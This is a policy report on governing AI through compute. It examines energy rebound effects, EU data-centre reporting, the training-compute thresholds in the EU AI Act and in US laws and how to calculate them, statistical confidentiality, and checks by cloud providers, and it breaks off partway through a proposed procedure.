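A rebound effect occurs when efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it, which cancels part of the expected saving. Suppose a service answers a million queries a day at 1 Wh each, using 1 MWh in total, and better software halves the energy per query. If the number of queries stays the same, the total falls to 0.5 MWh. If queries increase to 1.5 million, the total falls only to 0.75 MWh, and if they increase to three million, it rises to 1.5 MWh. Economists call such a rise Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient use of coal was leading to higher coal consumption.

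The OECD mentioned rebound effects in 2022 as a possible indirect impact. Luccioni and colleagues treat them as central, and argue that cheaper and more efficient AI encourages companies to add it to more products, which increases demand for hardware. In their view, technical improvements alone therefore cannot guarantee less environmental harm.

The main objection is that similar warnings during the dot-com boom were wrong. The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet pointed out in 2021 that this was partly because forecasters had poor data and underestimated improvements in efficiency. According to a study by Masanet and others included in the OECD's review, data centres' computing demand grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6%. David Patterson of Google and his co-authors predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of AI training would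 level off and then shrink.

Luccioni and colleagues accept that the earlier forecasts failed and agree with Koomey and Masanet that companies should publish better data. But they argue that AI may not follow the same path, and that more efficient models do not necessarily reduce total consumption.

The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures applied to the same mix of tasks, the number of tasks would have risen at least fifteenfold. But users also moved to more demanding tasks, so the actual increase is unknown.

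These figures do not prove that efficiency caused the growth. Better models might have attracted many of the same users even if the energy per task had stayed constant. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to separate the effect of lower costs on use from the effect of better quality, and the companies hold most of that data. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that efficiency will keep consumption flat, but not to estimate the size of the rebound.

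### What data centres in the EU must report

The European Union has gone further than the OECD by making reporting compulsory. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report to a European database. That is enough to power about 390 H100s at 1.27 kW per chip, so the rules cover fairly small AI clusters. Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, through a national scheme if their country has one.

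Operators must report the data centre's name, owner, operator, location and type, along with a set of measurements. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre industry association, lists 18 indicators for energy and sustainability, two for server and storage capacity, and four for data traffic. The capacity indicators look the most useful for estimating compute, but EUDCA says operators have to include only equipment installed after 6 June 2024.

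The Commission can see every report, and each member state can see those for its own territory. Both must keep the figures for individual data centres confidential. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the EU.

The first reports, which covered 2023, were incomplete. Many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, and no member state could supply full information, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance*, by Beucker, Marx and colleagues, says the Commission's consultants had data from over 700 facilities for their second report. That is close to the total required to report, which IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) puts at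 roughly 770, but facilities that report may still leave out some figures.

Some published averages are also easy to misread. Renewable sources supplied 87% of the energy data centres used in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The EU's method lets operators count certificates for renewable electricity, so the percentage doesn't show how much fossil fuel power stations burned to supply the data centres.

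More information on individual sites may soon be public. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a label for each data centre, with grades from A to G for PUE and WUE. A PUE of 1.15 or less would earn an A, and a PUE above 1.9 a G, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). Under the European Commission's draft annexes (2026), the label would also give the site's name, operator and location. If the European Parliament and the Council did not object, the database would produce the first labels by 15 August 2027 and make them public, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). But PUE and WUE are ratios, so a 1 MW site and a 100 MW site can earn the same grades.

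### What energy reports show about compute

The confidential EU reports give the authorities a list of large data centres, with the operator and location of each. If the authorities know which chips a data centre contains, they can also use the electricity consumed by its computing equipment to estimate a rough upper limit on the work it could have done. The reports provide more than the OECD's cloud count because the reporting duty also covers private clusters that nobody else can rent.

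The reports contain much less information about what happened inside the data centres. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers and the operator supplies space, power and cooling. The Commission allows these operators to collect customers' figures through an anonymous internal system, so the operator's report doesn't have to show which customer used the most energy. The categories in EUDCA's summary don't include the type of accelerator, the share of work that was AI, or the split between training and inference.

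Annual totals also don't show how much energy individual jobs use. The hypothetical training run above used 3.29 GWh, less than 0.4% of the 876 GWh that a data centre with a constant load of 100 MW consumes in a year. A run that used a hundred times as much energy would account for more than a third, but a rise in inference could produce the same total. The reports also come late, since an operator would not have to report on a January 2026 run until May 2027.

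Tracking electricity use alone can miss almost all of the growth in compute. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing done in data centres grew by 550%, while their electricity use rose by only 6%.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to include each model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation. They must give this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, but they don't have to publish it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

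A developer that doesn't know its model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used. An energy figure estimated this way can't serve as an independent check on the compute figure. But the documentation must also describe the computing resources used for training, including the number of operations, so the AI Office can ask for training compute directly instead of inferring it from energy consumption.

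## What do compute thresholds in AI law count, and how well do they work?

Laws that use compute to decide which AI developers to supervise set a compute threshold, which is a fixed number of operations for training a single model rather than a limit on a country's total compute. The developer counts the operations, and if they exceed the threshold, extra legal duties apply to the model or its developer.

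### Why lawmakers chose compute

Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to act on, for four reasons:

- It is detectable. Frontier training takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. One estimate in the paper is that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above roughly 100 MW, existed in 2023.
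- It is excludable. Two users can't use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can cut others off. Once someone has published an algorithm or a trained model, nobody can take back the copies.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, but they have no comparable measure of talent.
- Its supply is concentrated. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, and one company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sold.

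The paper also explains why rules on how people use AI would not be enough. A finished model can run on little hardware, so copies are hard to find, and thieves could steal a model that its developer never released. Some risks could arise inside the company before release. Regulators could intervene earlier, while a frontier model is being trained, which is easier to detect because it takes so much hardware.

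These advantages mostly apply to hardware, but the laws usually count the operations used to train a model. Sastry and colleagues recognise this difference. A cluster's specifications show whether it could train a model of a given size, while the compute used in training determines whether a rule applies to the model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives more reasons for counting training compute. Developers can estimate it before training begins, unlike a benchmark score. It is also harder to manipulate, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods will usually get a worse model. And it rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities.

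The paper estimates that renting hardware for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates look low. At the paper's price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, 10^25 operations would cost about $12.6 million if the chips ran 16-bit calculations at 40% utilisation. None of these amounts includes staff or earlier experiments.

### The thresholds in the laws

Most of the thresholds are at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, though the duties attached to them differ.

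| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for a presumption of systemic risk | The Commission can designate models below the threshold | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for models; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
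| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Above that amount, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech would still fall outside the rules.

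President Biden's order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on the first day of his second term, required companies to tell the government about planned training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting models, and the results of safety tests. It also required owners to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second if its machines were in one data centre and connected by fast links. This was the only threshold in the four laws based on speed, which most national compute figures also measure.

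The order's two main limits are consistent, since a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. But the order did not specify the numerical precision for the speed limit, so an owner would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach it at 16-bit precision and about half as many at 8-bit.

California's SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature originally wanted to select developers partly by a $100 million threshold for compute spending, but amendments agreed with the governor replaced this with a revenue test like California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes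 company revenue into account.

Revenue is easier to check than compute because companies already keep audited accounts, and a revenue test protects universities and small firms even if training becomes cheap. However, a regulator can learn little from a company's revenue about what its models can do. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a frontier model without reaching $500 million in revenue. In California, it would still have the basic duties but not the additional ones.

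Other countries have gone less far. Heim and Koessler mention an early Chinese draft law that listed training compute among several criteria for "critical AI". According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to require testing.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

The European Commission lets developers use any method that gives a sufficiently accurate result, and describes two. The first starts from the model and its data. For large language models of the common "dense" type, which use all their parameters at every step, the formula is:

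C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (mostly the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

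Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to the German magazine article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation. For 10,000 accelerators with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40%, the calculation goes as follows:

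1. Actual speed: 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
2. Time to reach 10^25 FLOP: 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
3. Time to reach 10^26 FLOP: ten times as long, or about 289 days.

A developer with this 10,000-chip cluster could cross the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours and the EU threshold in a month, but would need most of a year to cross California's. With 100,000 such chips, it could cross California's in 29 days.

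Where both kinds of data are public, analysts can check one method against the other. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the first method gives. The two estimates would match if utilisation had averaged about 35% over those hours.

Parameter counts alone can mislead, as two of the Commission's examples show. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold for general-purpose models because its training used only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much data.

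The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. H100s can do about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so a developer that trained at 8 bits could report up to twice as many operations from the same chips in the same month. One developer might then cross the threshold while another with identical hardware did not.

The largest sites could also reach the thresholds quickly. If Colossus 2 could use all its chips for one job at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three hours and 10^26 in about 32 hours.

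### What counts towards the EU threshold

Under the European Commission's general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes:

- pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data), fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters
- generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the developer throws away
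- the earlier training of any existing weights that the developer builds into the model.

If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. The same rule seems to cover the answers that a model generates and learns from in reinforcement learning, though the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

Developers may leave out:

- public synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it apart from other public data
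- evaluations and safety tests
- experiments that only taught the researchers something
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores another model's answers
- the training of the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

The exemption for distillation could keep a capable model well below the EU threshold. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a smaller model with 20 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the parent. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the parent's text takes about two operations per parameter and token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Without the parent's own training, the total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, although the smaller model may have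 much of the parent's ability.

This may not exempt a developer that distils its own model, because the Commission treats any later development by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle. But the Commission also names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it is unclear how that principle applies. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute.

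The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This margin hardly matters for frontier models, because Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, or 30% in little more than two months.

A developer must estimate the total compute before its main training run. If it expects to cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission and must explain how it made the estimate. It can argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk, for example because benchmark results show that the model isn't among the most advanced. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue in the meantime. It can't get an exemption by pointing to its safety measures. The Commission can also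 designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI developer Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss risky models. One of her examples is that much smaller models, such as Llama 3 8B, outperformed Falcon 180B.

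The example compares model size, but it also holds for training compute. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B, the better model, had eight billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly a fifth as much.

Cohere itself makes similar points in *The Limits of Thresholds*, arguing that compute is not the same as capability or risk and that FLOP has limitations as a unit. As a smaller developer than OpenAI or Google, Cohere has a commercial interest in which models the rules cover, but the argument about Falcon doesn't depend on who makes it.

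Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They argue that more compute tends to reduce a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Because none of these links is perfect, they call compute only "a very crude proxy" for risk, citing Hooker in support. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Koessler also worked on, adds that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

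They disagree with Hooker about the purpose of a threshold. They think it should be a first filter that picks out models for notification, evaluation and risk assessment. The results of those tests, rather than the compute figure, should determine which safety measures a developer must take. Other laws also use numerical thresholds as a first filter. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although that number does not mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

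This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the developer of such a model has to pay for some tests and paperwork, and a regulator can then lift the other requirements. It works less well against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, since a model that never reaches the threshold may never get the evaluation that would reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler leave part of this problem to other laws. The American order's lower limit for biological models was one attempt to deal with it. The Commission's power to designate models is another, but the Commission first has to find out that a capable small model exists.

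### More capability from less training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued for two years, a developer could match the performance of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

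Heim and Koessler point out that regulators might need to raise thresholds as well as lower them, as chips become cheaper and small firms cross a line that only large ones could reach before, or as experience shows that models of a given size are safe. Whether to raise or lower them depends on whether the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models of the day. The EU has mixed the two, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models but presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed number.

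Reinforcement learning has undermined Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute. They made it partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14% in their data. But developers have since used far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that earn a high score. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so counting only pre-training would have missed about half of the total.

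*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can fail. The EU and California avoided the worst of this problem by also counting later training.

Even when all training compute is counted, a newer model can have a lower total than an older one. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. According to Epoch, OpenAI could improve its models faster by doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller model than by pre-training another very large one. Both models probably exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a threshold between their totals would have covered only GPT-4.5, the older and weaker model. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary because reinforcement learning would also need more and more compute.

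Users and developers can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer or choose the best of many answers. The thresholds don't count this computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes it as one of four ways to reach frontier performance while staying under a threshold. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model. The EU's rule on existing weights should cover some of these three.

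Heim and Koessler cite research in which enhancements after pre-training improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would have. With an improvement equivalent to ten times the compute, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25, eight times the EU threshold, although its official total might hardly change. *Beyond Training* still considers training compute a useful way to find potentially capable models, but objects that a threshold doesn't govern what happens once a model is in use.

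### How many models are above the threshold?

When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, very few models had been trained with that much compute. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

The rise is expected, because the threshold is fixed while the industry grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every five and a half months. At a slightly slower rate of four times a year, training compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that only the largest models reach at first will apply to many more models within a few years.

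*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. If a law instead used a relative threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, it would apply to a median of only 14–16 new models a year. But developers would find such a rule harder to plan for, because a competitor's training run could move the threshold. The rule would also work only if someone knew how much compute the largest run had used.

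The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't have that commercial motive, also supported a revision. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update.

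Raising the threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer developers, but more of the efficient smaller models would fall below it. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the EU would no longer presume that Llama 3.1 405B posed a systemic risk. That may be reasonable for a model from 2024, but it would be harder to defend for a new model trained with the same compute and much better methods.

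### What the OECD's consultation found

Separately from its work on national compute, the OECD held a public consultation in 2024, titled *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Its questions included how far thresholds based on computing power were appropriate for reducing risk, and which alternatives would be valuable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a later OECD blog post, also mentions an expert survey.

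*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) almost certainly reports the results, since it covers a public consultation and an expert survey from August to October 2024. In the survey, 166 experts rated their agreement with 98 statements. According to the abstract, participants generally agreed that several groups should help set thresholds and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. They were divided on what role training compute should play.

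The first result fits Heim and Koessler's view that compute thresholds should be used alongside capability tests. The division over compute suggests that even people who accept several kinds of threshold disagree about whether compute should be one of them. The survey predates the spread of reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning, so opinions may have changed.

### Figures that only developers have

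It has become harder for outsiders to judge how well the thresholds work. Researchers can calculate the training compute of open models such as Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published the necessary data. Developers of closed models generally don't publish this data, and there are no reliable public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 to compare with the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. Researchers can't infer training compute from a new model's benchmark scores either, because better methods or more computation at inference could also explain the scores.

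Regulators know more, but most of what they know comes from developers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check that a reported total is correct or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

The AI Office's requests for documents have legal force because the Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety, security and monitoring of models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office can use such requests to check the figures of developers it already knows about, but it would need other sources of information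 to find a large training run that nobody had reported.

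## Can national compute statistics help a regulator supervise frontier developers?

National compute statistics could show a regulator where in a country a very large training run is possible, but only if they included cluster sizes. They can't identify a developer or a model. Even if a statistical office knew those details, confidentiality rules would normally stop it from sharing them. A regulator therefore has to learn about individual companies from developers, cluster owners and cloud providers.

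### What a supervisor needs to know

To decide whether a law with a compute threshold applies to a new model, a regulator needs to identify the model and its developer, and to know how much compute the training took, when the run took place and which cluster it ran on. The dates and the cluster are useful mainly for checking the developer's compute figure, because the size of the cluster and the length of the run limit how much computation was possible.

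The OECD's cloud data covers little of this.

| What the supervisor needs | Closest item in the OECD's data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cloud provider | The customers who rent the chips |
| Model | None | Everything |
| Training compute | Types of chip on offer, and the tier of the best one | Number of chips, hours of use, utilisation |
| Dates of the run | Date of the data snapshot | When anyone used the chips |
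| Cluster | Availability zone | Number and size of clusters in the zone, and all private clusters |

A few cloud providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models. But a regulator can't learn from a list of the chips Google rents out in Belgium which chips Google uses for its own models.

The OECD maps compute partly because governments have legal authority over their own territory. Boxi Wu, a co-author of the 2023 cloud census, similarly told Time that the location of compute affects which countries shape ideas about what is safe. This is a good argument where the law regulates data centres, but the EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. If a company trained a model in Texas and sold it in France, no EU member state's compute statistics would include the training run.

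### Two countries with the same total

Two hypothetical countries, different from the earlier pair, both have 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Country A has all of them in one availability zone, connected as a single cluster. Country B has 100 zones with a cluster of 1,000 in each.

At 40% utilisation, Country A's cluster runs at 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. One of Country B's clusters runs at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and would take a hundred times as long.

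| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Combined peak speed | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Zones in Tier 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Share of zones in Tier 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Time for the largest cluster to reach 10^25 FLOP | about 3 days | about 289 days |
| Time for the largest cluster to reach 10^26 FLOP | about 29 days | about 8 years |

Country A and Country B have the same number of chips, the same total speed and the same share of top-tier zones. Country B has a hundred times as many top-tier zones but no cluster suitable for frontier training, so a supervisor who used the number of zones to look for frontier training would pick the wrong country. That number would be a fair measure for a ministry that wanted to spread access, since Country B has followed what the OECD calls a scale-out policy and Country A a scale-up policy.

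A regulator in Country B still couldn't rule out a large run. If a developer linked ten of the clusters and the slower connections cut utilisation to 30%, the run would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days. Whether that is possible depends on the network between the sites, which neither the zone count nor the national total covers. The regulator also couldn't assume that real zones resemble Country A's, because a zone may contain several data centres and the clusters of many customers.

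### Why statistical offices withhold the figures

Statisticians would need the size of each cluster to tell Country A from Country B. Cloud providers don't publish cluster sizes, so someone would have to survey them. A survey would raise confidentiality problems that the OECD's present data does not raise.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 2014. Under Principle 6, statistical agencies must keep the data they collect on individual people and companies "strictly confidential" and use it "exclusively for statistical purposes". In its guidelines on the principles, the United Nations (2014) recommends penalties for staff who deliberately break this rule, citing an American law under which offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

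The UK Statistics Authority's *Delivering better statistics for better decisions* (2016) calls for easier access to data held across the British government, but keeps a limit on its use. The Office for National Statistics may analyse confidential data for statistics and research but "never for operational reasons". That limit would rule out using the data to decide which AI developer to investigate.

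Confidentiality also affects what an office can publish, because a total may reveal one company's answer. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a technical guide to protecting statistical tables, describes three common rules. An office that uses them treats a total as unsafe if:

- fewer than a minimum number of companies contributed to it, usually three (the minimum frequency rule)
- the largest one or few companies account for more than a set share of it (the dominance rule)
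- what remains after subtracting the two largest contributions is less than a set percentage of the largest one (the p% rule).

Suppose five companies in a country operate 600,000, 350,000, 30,000, 15,000 and 5,000 accelerators, a total of one million, and the statistical office sets p at 10%. Subtracting the two largest figures from the total leaves 50,000, which is less than 10% of 600,000, so the office has to withhold the total. If it published the total, the second-largest company could subtract its own 350,000 and conclude that the largest had at most 650,000, only 8% above the true number.

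Ownership of frontier compute is normally concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and a country with one giant site may have a single dominant owner. If one company owned Country A's cluster, the statistical office could not publish the country's total, but Country B's office could publish its total if 40 companies of similar size owned the clusters there. The international table would then show 100,000 accelerators for Country B, which has no large cluster, and a blank for Country A, which does.

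Withholding one country's figure is often not enough to keep it secret. If the OECD published a total of 3 million accelerators for a group of countries, and figures for every country except Country A that added up to 2.9 million, anyone could work out that Country A had 100,000. To prevent this, the OECD would have to leave out the total or withhold a second country's figure, which statisticians call secondary suppression. A statistical office can instead alter the numbers slightly, according to sdcTools. Altered figures may be acceptable to an investment planner, but a regulator can't use them to check what a company has declared.

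### Should statistics and supervision stay apart?

The main argument for separation is that companies answer surveys more honestly when the answers can't be used against them. A company that fears exposure may refuse to respond or, if the survey is compulsory, give false figures. The OECD's unnamed cloud provider shows that this concern is realistic for AI compute. If a survey answer could lead to an investigation, a company close to a legal threshold would have a reason to underreport its chips, and both the statistics and the supervision would get worse.

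The damage could also spread to surveys of prices, wages or trade, which depend on the same promise. The United Nations warns that even minor breaches can discredit other government institutions and that the loss of trust is almost impossible to reverse. A government would risk losing a lot of good economic data to learn about perhaps a dozen companies.

There are serious arguments for linking compute statistics to AI oversight. If they were kept strictly separate, a statistical office might learn from a survey that a company had built a 100,000-chip cluster, but be forbidden to tell an AI regulator that had never heard of it. Secrecy also protects companies less than it used to, because Epoch AI publishes estimates for named sites. Companies would also prefer to fill in one form rather than two, especially if the forms defined an accelerator or a cluster differently.

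A regulator can pass data to a statistical office without breaking the promise. The United Nations says statistical offices should have access to administrative records, the data that other public bodies collect for their own work, partly so that companies don't have to answer the same questions twice. An AI regulator could therefore collect figures on clusters under its own legal powers and give the statistical office a copy. Companies would know from the start that the regulator could act on their answers, and the office could publish any totals that passed its tests.

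This seems the better arrangement, but it requires a regulator with the power to demand the data. In a country without one, the statistical office may be the only body that can compel companies to answer, and it could tell the government little beyond national totals.

### Notifications and cluster reports

Developers' notifications come closest to giving a supervisor the information it needs. In the EU, a notification identifies the developer and the model and gives the estimated training compute, and the technical documentation must also state the training time. The AI Act doesn't expressly require developers to name the cluster they used, though the AI Office could request that.

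The company under supervision supplies nearly all of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that self-reporting may become less reliable as companies have more to gain from obscuring their results. It also criticises the American executive order and the EU AI Act for lacking practical ways to gather evidence, such as random inspections.

Reports from cluster owners could provide a partial check. President Biden's order required owners to report the location of each cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Country A's cluster is exactly at the computing threshold, so its owner would have had to report it after adding one more accelerator. Every cluster in Country B is below a hundredth of that threshold.

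Heim and colleagues expected this rule to miss some clusters capable of frontier training, and a simple calculation supports this. A cluster of 60,000 of the same accelerators has a peak speed of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, well below the limit. At 40% utilisation, a training run on it would reach 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for models, in about 48 days. The government would have depended on the developer to report the run.

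Since the order was revoked, the closest equivalent among the rules discussed so far is the EU's energy reporting, which doesn't cover chip type. Even a complete register of clusters would not show who was renting them. Colossus 2, for example, serves several AI developers.

### What cloud providers can check

Cloud providers know who rents their chips. Heim and colleagues propose that these providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Providers would keep records, check certain facts, protect models against theft and, in some cases, cut off customers who broke the rules. The proposal covers only customers who use enough compute to develop or deploy frontier models.

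Much of the necessary information already exists, according to the paper, which draws on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used |
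| Power use and network traffic of a cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training |
| Activity of individual machines | Some do | Compute actually used, and type of work |
| Code and training data | No | Which model the customer is training, and how |

A cloud provider can use billing records alone to calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute use, which Heim and colleagues treat as part of "compute accounting". Suppose a customer rents 20,000 accelerators with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s for 60 days. The chips could perform at most 20,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^25, four times the EU threshold. But the customer might have divided this compute between several models or used most of it for inference, so the provider would have reason to ask the customer about it but no proof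 that the threshold applied.

Providers could narrow this down with technical data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to involve tens of thousands of accelerators working at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. They propose the following procedure:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that are capable of frontier training.
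2. It runs or simulates known types of work on them and records the patterns.
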